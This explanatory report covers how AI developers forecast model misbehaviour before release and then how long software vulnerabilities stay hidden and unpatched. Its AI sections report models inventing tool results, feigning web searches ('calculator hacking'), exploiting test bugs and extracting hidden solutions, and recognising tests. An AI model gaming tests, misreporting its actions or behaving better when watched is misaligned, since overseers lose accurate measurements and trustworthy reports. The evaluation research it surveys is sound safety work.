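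They tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. All four were GPT-5-series models that reason in text before they answer. The grader checked for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to invented tool results.

The simulation was compared with OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts tests, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Nine categories appear in both the simulation and these tests. In 13 cases, a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the existing tests did so in 7 (54%). When smaller changes are included, the gap narrows to 20 correct predictions against 16, out of 27 cases.

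Three of the six misses by the existing tests involved extremist content. The tests had found no such content from any of the models, so they could not predict changes in the real rate, which varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

The rule of three also helps explain how rare a new misbehaviour can be before an audit is likely to miss it. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations. If they had seen no cases of a behaviour, the rule would have put the ceiling on its rate at 3/700,000, or about 0.0004%. They assumed, more cautiously, that the audit would reliably notice a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour. To be caught reliably, a behaviour then has to be common enough to appear about 20 times on average, a threshold of 20/700,000, or roughly 0.003%. They found nothing new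 above that threshold, but a behaviour just below it could still occur almost 30,000 times a day in a service with a billion daily uses.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times a day.

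### Where the forecasts failed

OpenAI calculated that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But when Williams and colleagues compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with a simple guess that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, they found no overall gain. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows three of its better forecasts and three of its worst, in cases per 100,000 replies.

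| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
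| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Many rates barely changed between the two models, so a forecast of "no change" was hard to beat. The simulation beat that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The simulation therefore did better where a forecast is most useful, but a developer can't tell in advance which categories those will be.

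The forecasts in the table were also made after the release. The researchers filed a first set before the release, then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. That protects against adjusting the forecasts to fit the results, but it doesn't test what OpenAI could have known at launch. The forecasts filed before the release did not reliably beat either the existing tests or the assumption of unchanged rates.

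The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. At a billion replies a day, a developer who trusted the forecast would have expected 17,000 cases and got 352,000.

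To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and conversations were the same, any difference had to come from the simulated environment. That difference explained most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the simulation generated replies through different software from the live service, which they say they have since corrected.

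OpenAI's tests before release had already missed calculator hacking once, even though it was common, because they measured only kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, and it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour that the researchers measured in that model. Users were probably little help in finding it, since someone who gets the right answer to a sum has no reason to complain about how the model reached it.

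Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 release. It flagged calculator hacking, so they conclude that it would have caught the problem in time. The result is encouraging, but it is a single success with a fairly common behaviour, and they call it limited evidence.

These forecasts also leave out much of what people do with AI models. The ChatGPT data did not include business accounts, conversations with attached files, or products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. The simulation generates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user and a new model would influence each other over several turns. However, simulating more turns did not improve the forecasts in early trials.

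AI agents are harder to test before release because they edit files and send requests over the internet, so testing them on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. When an AI judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it at first chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. Once the simulating model had access to the original code, past tool responses and other records, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

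Outside researchers have no access to private conversations, but public ones could give them a rough warning, though not a precise rate. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time.

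### How long testers get

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. For o3, in April 2025, testers had only days, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the change "reckless".

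The evidence from 2026 is less direct. Forkast reports that the US government cleared GPT-5.6 for public release on 26 June, under a voluntary arrangement that gives evaluators early access, and that the model went live on 9 July. That 13-day gap is little help in estimating how long evaluators had the model before it was cleared. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the usual practice until recently was to test the final version shortly before launch. Apollo, which tests models for AI companies, argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees throughout development, partly because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it to the public.

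How much evidence extra days of testing add depends on how long each task takes. A developer with enough computers can run a million short prompts in an afternoon, but if a task takes an agent a full day, running 1,000 copies for ten days gives only 10,000 trials. Even if all of them go well, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03% by the rule of three. Testers also need time to follow up odd results, and extra computers can't fully replace that time.

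*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes that the law require at least ten days of safety testing, possibly rising to 90, before a company may use a powerful new model internally. The argument for a longer wait is that problems involving memory, long tasks or large groups of agents are harder to bring out quickly.

### When a model recognises a test

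All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. If it detects the test and behaves better as a result, more prompts of the same kind won't help, because even three billion clean results would show only that the model rarely fails when it is being tested.

Most tests are easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It seems to have recognised most of the traditional tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The low figure for simulated conversations is one of the strongest arguments for replaying real conversations as tests.

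Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from tests of misaligned behaviour, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. The researchers also judged that such thoughts affected the model's decisions more often in those tests than in simulated conversations. In a separate post from March 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

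Training can make a model more likely to recognize that it is being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, recalled that when he first saw this behavior, an earlier model remarked in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases that it might be in a test. With o3, some of the training intended to make the model better behaved at least doubled its awareness of being tested. A developer who saw fewer test failures after such training could not be sure how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

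A model can also spoil a test by cheating. The evaluation group METR tried to estimate the longest software tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR considered none of the values reliable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The test still revealed the cheating before the wider public had the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that some safety researchers find it reassuring when misbehaviour is this easy to see.

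Subtler behaviour, such as a model mentioning that it is being tested, is harder to interpret. According to Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The new model may be worse at recognising tests, which would make its results more trustworthy than its predecessor's. Or it may recognise them just as often but mention it less, and testers would then have lost one of the few signs that a model might behave worse after release than it did in tests.

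## How long security flaws stay hidden in widely used software

A vulnerability can get past every test before release and stay in a program for years. Researchers can measure how long because software projects keep a dated record of each change to their source code.

### Dating a flaw

Programmers call each saved change a commit. To measure a flaw's lifetime, a researcher finds the commit that fixed it, traces the flaw back to the commit that introduced it, and counts the time between the two.

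Tracing the origin is the hard part. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, often do it themselves, by adding a line that begins "Fixes:" and names the commit that caused the bug. In most other projects, researchers have to infer it. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, used a standard command, git blame, that shows when each line of a program last changed. They ran it on lines that a fix removed and on lines next to those it added, then took a weighted average of the dates:

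estimated date of introduction = (*b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + …) / (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + …)

Each *d* is the date of an earlier commit, and each *b* is the number of lines that trace back to it. If six lines last changed in 2010 and two in 2018, the estimate is 2012.

Alexopoulos and colleagues checked their method for estimating how long vulnerabilities stay hidden against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins others had already established. A single estimate could easily be wrong by two years, but the errors mostly cancelled out, and the estimated average lifetime was only 117 days too long. The method therefore works for large groups of flaws but not for individual ones.

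According to *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, it takes at least four commits on average to create a flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues measure a flaw's lifetime from the first of these commits to the last one needed for the fix.

A flaw's lifetime ends when developers fix the flaw, which may be long after an attacker first found it. The fix date is a better guide to when the developers found the flaw, since they usually fix flaws within weeks of learning about them. The lifetime doesn't include the time users take to install the fix.

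### Why the published figures differ

The largest collection of bug lifetimes comes from the Linux kernel. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) used the "Fixes:" lines in kernel commits to measure the lifetimes of 125,183 bugs from 2005 to January 2026. The mean lifetime was 2.1 years and the median 0.7 years. Developers fixed 86.5% of the bugs within five years. The longest-lived bug, in a tool for configuring network hardware, lasted 20.7 years.

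The records that Qu calls vulnerabilities cover bugs of every kind. Only 158 include a CVE number, the identifier for a flaw listed in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The collection also misses many bugs, because only about 28% of the commits that mention a fix have a proper "Fixes:" line.

Studies limited to vulnerabilities report longer lifetimes. GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021) covers shared packages on GitHub, the largest site for open-source code. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) covers encryption libraries. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses rare data on vulnerabilities that had no public fix (zero-days) and for which somebody had secretly built working attacks.

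| Study | Flaws covered | Count starts | Count stops | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu | 125,183 Linux kernel bugs of all kinds | Commit that caused the bug | Commit that fixed it | Mean 2.1 years, median 0.7 |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,436 vulnerabilities in 11 projects | Known or estimated date of first cause | Last commit of the fix | Mean 4.1 years, median 3.0 |
| Blessing and colleagues | 201 vulnerabilities in 3 encryption libraries | Release of first affected version | Release of the fix | Mean 5.1 years, median 4.2 |
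| GitHub | Vulnerabilities in packages for six languages | Earliest version listed as affected | Public disclosure | Typically 218 weeks (4.2 years) |
| Ablon and Bogart | Over 200 secret attack tools and the flaws they use | Private discovery | Flaw becomes public | Mean 6.9 years |

Much of the gap between the first two rows arises because they cover different kinds of flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues found a mean lifetime of 3.6 years among 885 kernel vulnerabilities with a known origin, compared with Qu's 2.1 years for all kernel bugs. Ordinary bugs tend to cause visible trouble, so people report them. But part of the difference may be artificial, because developers often don't request a CVE number for a security flaw they catch before the next release, which leaves many short-lived flaws out of the count.

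GitHub's figure is probably too high because, as GitHub acknowledges, security notices often say that a flaw affects "version 5 and earlier" even if it first appeared in version 4. GitHub counted from the earliest version covered by that wording. Blessing and colleagues excluded projects that consistently wrote their notices this way.

The RAND figure, by contrast, counts only the time after a skilled searcher has found the flaw, so it leaves out the years before that. A quarter of the flaws became public within a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the collection. An attacker could therefore use the same flaw for years without the software's maintainers knowing about it.

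Others in the field doubt that these flaws are typical. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, from the exploit seller Exodus, says flaws stay hidden for closer to one year on average and three years at most. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the sample is small and shows how often flaws became public, not how often rival attackers secretly found the same ones.

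### The bias from flaws nobody has found

All these studies can count only flaws that somebody has found. Recent code looks better than it is because its long-lived flaws are still missing from the data. By January 2026, a known bug introduced in 2022 could have lasted at most about four years. Qu's figures for four different years show how large the apparent improvement is.

| Year introduced | Share fixed within a year | Average lifetime in years | Bugs found so far |
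|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0% | 9.9 | 1,033 |
| 2014 | 31% | 3.9 | 3,991 |
| 2018 | 54% | 1.7 | 11,334 |
| 2022 | 69% | 0.8 | 11,090 |

A calculation shows how much of this could appear without any real change. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which developers find the same fraction of the remaining flaws each year. Suppose flaws from every year follow that pattern, with the same true average lifetime of 4.1 years. By January 2026, developers would have found 98% of the flaws from mid-2010 but only 57% of those from mid-2022. The average lifetime of the flaws found so far would be 3.7 years for 2010 and 1.5 years for 2022.

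Qu recognises this problem and suggests comparing the share of bugs fixed within a year instead. That is fairer, but it still includes only the bugs found so far. In the same imaginary example, the share would rise from 22% to 38%.

The real rise is larger, so developers may well have become faster. Qu credits better automatic testing, including syzkaller, a fuzzing tool for the kernel that appeared in 2015. But how much faster they became is very uncertain. About 7,650 of the known bugs from 2022, or 69%, took less than a year to fix. If developers eventually find another 3,100 from that year, the share will drop to 54%, the current figure for 2018. The 2018 figure would probably fall too, but by less. The 0% for 2010 is hard to believe for a project as active as Linux, and probably means that developers seldom used the "Fixes:" line at the time.

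Sorting flaws by the year of the fix gives the opposite impression. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of a vulnerability when fixed rose by about 43 days a year. This comparison is also biased, because a three-year-old project can't contain a ten-year-old flaw. The distribution of ages stayed exponential while its average grew. Its shape should have changed if the average rose because programmers were creating fewer new flaws, leaving mostly old ones to fix. When GitHub ran an automatic checker on several thousand popular projects, it found that a line written in 2020 was as likely to introduce a potential vulnerability as one written in 2016.

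### Why ordinary use rarely exposes a vulnerability

Triggering a vulnerability usually takes an input that no ordinary user would send. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, is an example. OpenSSL let one computer check that a connection was still open by sending a short message, stating its length, and asking for it back. The flawed versions didn't check the stated length. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent thousands, and receive whatever was next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords. Normal software states the correct length, so normal connections never revealed the flaw, however many there were.

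Log4Shell, the Log4j flaw, also took unusual input to trigger. Log4j treated certain text in a log entry as an instruction to contact another computer, which could lead Log4j to run an attacker's code. Typing an ordinary name or search term into a website would not have triggered the flaw.

Some flaws also appear only under unusual conditions. Qu describes a kernel bug that gradually used up memory and lasted from August 2006 to August 2025. The developer who fixed it could reproduce it by running a particular test repeatedly for about 20 minutes. In Qu's data, race conditions, which appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, lasted 5.1 years on average. Bugs in which a program tries to use missing data, which often crash it at once, lasted an average of 2.2 years.

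*Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks* (Lohn, 2018) lists four ways defenders discover or remove a secret flaw, none of which depends on ordinary use of the software. They catch an attacker using it, find it in testing, notice it while revising the code, or remove it by accident during a revision.

The last two depend on programmers returning to the same code. Lohn compared successive versions of the Firefox browser and fitted a curve to the share of lines that had changed after *n* versions:

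*P* = *A*(1 − e^(−*λn*))

Here *λ* sets the pace of revision and *A* is the share of lines that programmers will ever change. *A* was about 78% for Firefox's C++ code and about 32% for its JavaScript. If these curves continue to hold, programmers will never change about a fifth of the C++ lines or two-thirds of the JavaScript ones. A well-disguised flaw in those lines will remain until somebody tests for it or catches an attack.

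The kernel data also suggest that heavy use is not enough to expose bugs quickly. Almost every Linux machine on the internet runs the code for IPv4, the internet's older addressing system, yet bugs there lasted 3.6 years on average. Bugs in the graphics code, which many servers hardly use, lasted 1.4 years. Qu thinks the difference is probably due to the graphics code's dedicated fuzzing equipment. IPv4 code is also older and may contain bugs that are harder to find, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of users.

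### Testing the "many eyes" claim

The programmer Eric Raymond argued in his late-1990s essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that with enough testers and fellow developers, somebody would soon understand almost any problem and see how to fix it. Three well-known flaws in open-source software are good tests of this claim because anyone could read the code and very many people relied on it.

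| Flaw | First release | Reach | Found or reported | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed (OpenSSL) | March 2012 | Up to 66% of websites | By early April 2014, after 2 years | Neel Mehta of Google and, independently, engineers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon |
| Log4Shell (Log4j) | September 2013 | At least 35,863 Java packages | November 2021, after 8 years | Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud |
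| Flaw in PHP's unserialize function | 2005 | PHP runs most websites, but the remote attack needs rare code | 2026, after about 21 years | The security firm Calif, using Anthropic's model Claude |

The table's figure for Heartbleed's reach comes from Blessing and colleagues. It is an upper limit, because sites running older versions of OpenSSL were not vulnerable to the flaw. The figure for Log4Shell is Google's count of affected packages in Maven Central, so it excludes private software.

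An estimated 70% of websites use the PHP language, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), a report on the PHP2Shell flaws. But the separate PHP flaw described in Calif's *MAD Bugs* can be exploited remotely only if a site's own code handles data in an uncommon way, and Calif found no real program that did. A second version of the attack lets someone who can already run PHP code on a machine get around restrictions on what that code may do.

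In all three cases, security specialists found the flaw after several years of heavy use had not revealed it. Heartbleed went two years without a public report, and then two teams found it within weeks of each other. That timing is better explained by specialists starting to examine the same code than by users steadily searching for flaws.

Experts may miss a flaw even when they are studying code close to it. Security researchers publicly demonstrated attacks through the Java feature behind Log4Shell in 2016, five years before anyone reported that Log4j was vulnerable to them. PHP's unserialize function, which turns stored text back into data, had attracted specialists since at least 2007. Calif recounts that one of them, Taoguang Chen, reported a long series of similar flaws in 2015. PHP's developers fixed the individual places Chen had identified but left the part containing the 2005 flaw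 unchanged. In 2017 they decided to stop classing such bugs as security problems, because programmers were not supposed to use the function on untrusted data. They would still fix the bugs, but without urgency, which gave researchers less reason to look for them.

Part of Raymond's claim holds. The flaws were easy to understand once somebody had found them. Heartbleed came from a missing length check, and the PHP flaw from a two-line omission. Publicity also brought OpenSSL many more skilled readers looking for flaws, although its number of users hardly changed. Blessing and colleagues count 33 known vulnerabilities introduced in the version that contained Heartbleed, compared with 12 to 28 in three other major versions, and suggest that the extra attention partly explains the difference.

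Qu (2026) found in *Who Writes the Bugs?* that kernel bugs fixed by their own author lasted 0.88 years on average, while those fixed by someone else lasted 2.59 years. Familiarity with the code probably helps, but authors also stop working on the code, so other people have to fix the oldest bugs. Qu also identified 117 prolific fixers, and the bugs they fixed had an average lifetime of 1.1 years. That figure overstates their advantage, because Qu chose only people whose average was at least 20% below the overall one.

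GitHub tested whether reviewers of popular packages would catch the most serious flaws before release. The most-used JavaScript packages had only flaws of low or moderate severity, but some of the biggest PHP packages had critical ones. GitHub concluded that critical flaws get through review as easily as minor ones.

### Whether AI is shortening lifetimes

AI models can do some of the skilled reading that popular software lacks. Calif gave Claude about 20 old reports of flaws in PHP's unserialize function and had it turn them into a list of patterns to look for. Claude then searched the current version of PHP and found the flaw from 2005. In a trial on an older version, the same method found all 12 flaws in an earlier set of reports. Some of those reports may have been among the ones Claude learned from, which weakens this evidence.

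The PHP case shows that AI can help clear old flaws, as can larger efforts such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but it doesn't show that new flaws are now fixed sooner. Clearing a backlog temporarily raises the average lifetime of fixed flaws. Suppose a project fixes 100 flaws a year at an average age of two years, and an AI search adds 50 with an average age of 14. The average age at repair rises from two years to six, even though the software is now safer.

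If the search continues, the average should later fall, because the old flaws are gone and the tool catches new ones early. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected this rise and fall after modern fuzzing tools spread around 2016. Up to 2020, they saw neither in the Linux kernel's memory flaws, the kind that fuzzing is best at finding. One reason may be that testers kept improving their methods and so kept finding old flaws. A fuzzing project found flaws in the kernel's USB code in 2017 and again in 2019, and a new technique then found more in code that others had already tested heavily. AI models are also improving quickly, so each new one may uncover old flaws that the last one missed.

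To find new flaws sooner, developers would have to check each change as it arrives. Qu built a model called VulnBERT to do this and tested it on kernel commits from 2024. It flagged 92.2% of the commits that introduced a known bug and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the safe ones. These scores imply that about half the test commits were harmful, but Qu's later figures put the real share near 9%. At that share, about one warning in eight would be false, so the warnings would still be useful. However, Qu could label a commit as harmful only if someone had already found the bug, so the test can't show how well VulnBERT would catch the flaws that now stay hidden for ten years.

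Measuring AI's effect on new flaws will take years. A fair comparison would use the share of flaws introduced in 2026 that developers found within a year, but the count of all flaws introduced that year will remain incomplete well into the 2030s because some will still be undiscovered.

Attackers can run the same searches. Ablon and Bogart suggested that outsiders rarely found the flaws in their collection because private and public researchers looked for different things with different methods. Their data end in 2016. If attackers and defenders now use similar models on the same public code, they will probably find the same flaws more often, and a flaw that went unnoticed for 20 years may become known to both within weeks.

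## From reported flaw to installed fix

Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until the people who run the software install a fix. First, somebody has to tell the maintainers, who have to confirm the report, write a patch and publish it. Attackers may exploit the flaw at any point before the fix is installed, and they can use the published patch to locate it.

### Why researchers report flaws privately

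Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the software's maintainer and waits an agreed period before publishing it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the researcher usually publishes 90 days after finding the flaw or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it.

The deadline is a compromise. Immediate publication would tell attackers about a flaw that nobody can fix yet. With no deadline, a busy or embarrassed maintainer could leave the flaw in place for years, and users wouldn't know to protect themselves in other ways.

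Waiting does little harm as long as nobody else finds the flaw. At the rate of 5.7% a year in Ablon and Bogart's collection, the chance that an outsider finds a particular flaw within 90 days is about 1.4%. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 90-day chance would be about 16%, and outsiders would find nearly 80 of every 500 flaws awaiting repair instead of seven.

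Maintainers also have to work out which reports are valid. For PHP, a small group of volunteers and paid developers does this. Each report gets a verdict only after one of them has read it and tried to reproduce the problem (Daubois, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, 2026). Between the start of July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce (PHP Foundation, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026).

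### How long maintainers take

Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Life of CVEs*, measured repair times across thousands of open-source projects by searching 3.1 billion commits for CVE numbers. They counted from the date the CVE was published or first mentioned in a commit to any project, whichever came first, to the last commit that mentioned it in the project under study. A flaw in a widely copied component can therefore have a different repair time in each project. The measure leaves out any wait between a private report and that start date, and the time users take to install the fix.

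The median was 34 days, and there was a 20% chance that a flaw would still be unfixed after 150 days. These figures come from the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard way of calculating the share of cases still open after *t* days:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₜ/*n*ₜ)

Here *d* is the number of fixes on a given day and *n* is the number of flaws open just before that day. If 100 flaws are open and developers fix 10 on the first day and 9 on the second, the share still open is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

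Both results are probably too optimistic, because the sample includes only cases fixed within 365 days of publication. Those make up 62,800 of the 97,700 flaw-project pairs that Przymus and colleagues identified. If the other 34,900 all took more than a year, the median for all pairs would be just under 150 days, over four times the published figure. Some of the late commits may only mention an old CVE number without fixing anything, so the true median could lie anywhere between those two figures.

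Projects with 5 to 50 core developers had a median repair time of 20 days, compared with 61 days for larger teams. Developers were faster to fix flaws that attackers could exploit over a network than flaws that required access to the machine. But none of these characteristics predicted repair times well. The data end in 2022, before maintainers began receiving large numbers of reports from AI tools.

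### What a patch tells attackers

Anyone can compare a patched program with the previous version and see which lines changed. This is especially easy with open-source software, because the maintainers publish the change itself. A skilled attacker can work out the flaw from those changes and attack people who have not yet updated.

Maintainers can reduce this risk by giving the patch privately to large hosting companies first, since each can protect many customers at once. But every extra recipient may leak it. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, the patch would stay secret about 90% of the time with 100 recipients, but only 37% of the time with 1,000.

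Time to exploit is the interval between a patch becoming available and the first known attack. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, put the mean at 63 days for 2018. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) put the estimated mean for 2025 at minus seven days, which means that the first known attack came, on average, seven days before the patch.

Kutscher concludes from this that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. A negative mean alone can't establish that, because a few very early attacks can pull the mean below zero. Suppose attackers exploit three flaws 2, 5 and 10 days after their patches, and a fourth 45 days before its patch. The mean is minus 7 days, even though three of the four attacks came after the patch.

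The figure also covers only flaws known to have been exploited, which are a small minority of published vulnerabilities, so it doesn't mean that a typical flaw is attacked a week before its patch. On the other hand, it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, some of which may have started very early.

When attackers exploit a flaw before a patch exists, installing the patch as soon as it is released can't prevent the first attacks, but it does limit how many people later attacks reach.

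### Project Glasswing and the repair backlog

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it was not yet willing to release publicly. Within a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

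Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table gives the results up to 22 May 2026, where "serious" means high or critical severity.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates the model rated serious | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by security specialists | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |
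| Serious flaws disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |
| Of those, described in a public notice | 65 |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking, which makes the 90.6% more credible than a figure based only on Anthropic's judgement. But they had checked only 28% of the candidates that the model rated serious. Anthropic projects that the full set contains nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which assumes that the unchecked candidates will prove to be serious flaws as often as the checked ones did. If the firms began with the most convincing candidates, the total will be lower. At the maintainers' request, Anthropic sent some of the 530 disclosed flaws without checking them, and for those it relied on the model's severity rating.

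Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530. Anthropic gives three reasons for the low share: much of the 90-day period remained, some patches appear without a public notice and are easy to miss, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

Anthropic also reports that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the 455 of 530 flaws that were still unpatched, including the slowest cases.

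A simple calculation shows why the maintainers' request makes sense. Suppose a project receives *a* valid reports a week and can fix *b* of them, where *a* is larger than *b*. If the maintainers handle reports in order, the wait for a new report after *t* weeks is

(*a* − *b*)*t*/*b* weeks

If maintainers receive ten reports a week and fix five, the wait for a fix grows by a week every week. After 13 weeks, a new report waits about 90 days, so from then on each deadline expires before the maintainers reach the flaw. Publishing flaws at the deadline is meant to hurry slow maintainers, but here it would reveal to attackers flaws that the maintainers had been too overworked to fix. Handling the most serious reports first helps, but it makes the others wait longer.

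However, slowing the reports doesn't speed up the repairs. The flaws just wait on Anthropic's list instead of the maintainers', and Anthropic's list already held another 827 confirmed serious flaws. While a flaw is on that list, the maintainers can't judge how urgent it is or warn anyone, and an attacker with a similar model may find it. The request therefore makes the most sense for minor flaws and the least for those that an attacker could easily find and use.

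Having more people write patches would help more than either choice. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of that speed to the companies fixing their own code rather than waiting for outside volunteers.

### PHP2Shell, from first signs to release

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. They affected every version since 5.4, released in 2012.

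In the table below, the dates up to the leak come from the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers. Most details of the attacks come from statements by Amazon and several security firms, collected by Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of the problem |
| 30 July 2026 | Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the same underlying fault |
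| 24 August | The security firm Wiz reports further ways to attack it |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record the first known attack attempt |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The two CVE numbers begin circulating online |
| 21 October, 02:00–08:00 UTC | The decoys record more attempts, apparently by several attackers |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | Scheduled time for the public release of the patches |
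| 24 October | A researcher publishes evidence of a successful attack on a decoy |
| 26 October | The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirms that attackers are exploiting the flaws |

The response time depends on what counts as discovery. In 2024 the developer was fixing another problem that an outside audit had revealed. The security team suspected that the new flaw might be exploitable but knew of no way to exploit it. Every possible fix risked breaking existing programs, creating new ways to crash a server, or forcing changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The team decided by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

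The response took about two years counting from 2024, but only 71 days from 11 August 2026, when Calif reported that an attack was possible. That is within the usual 90-day deadline. An outside researcher with the same deadline might have forced a decision in 2024, but with no known attack, the team had good reason to fix other flaws first.

The reports in August suggest that different teams may now find the same flaw almost at once. Calif and OpenAI reported the same flaw on the same day, and Wiz's report came 13 days later. Calif was working under a programme run by OpenAI, so the two teams were connected, although the PHP Foundation describes OpenAI's report as independent. One case in which several teams were studying the same program is not enough to estimate a general rate of rediscovery, but it suggests that the old figure of 5.7% a year is a poor guide for popular software.

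The leak on 20 October came two days before the planned release. The developers brought the release forward by a day, and one of them, Daniel Scherzer, published the changes at 6:30 a.m. after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

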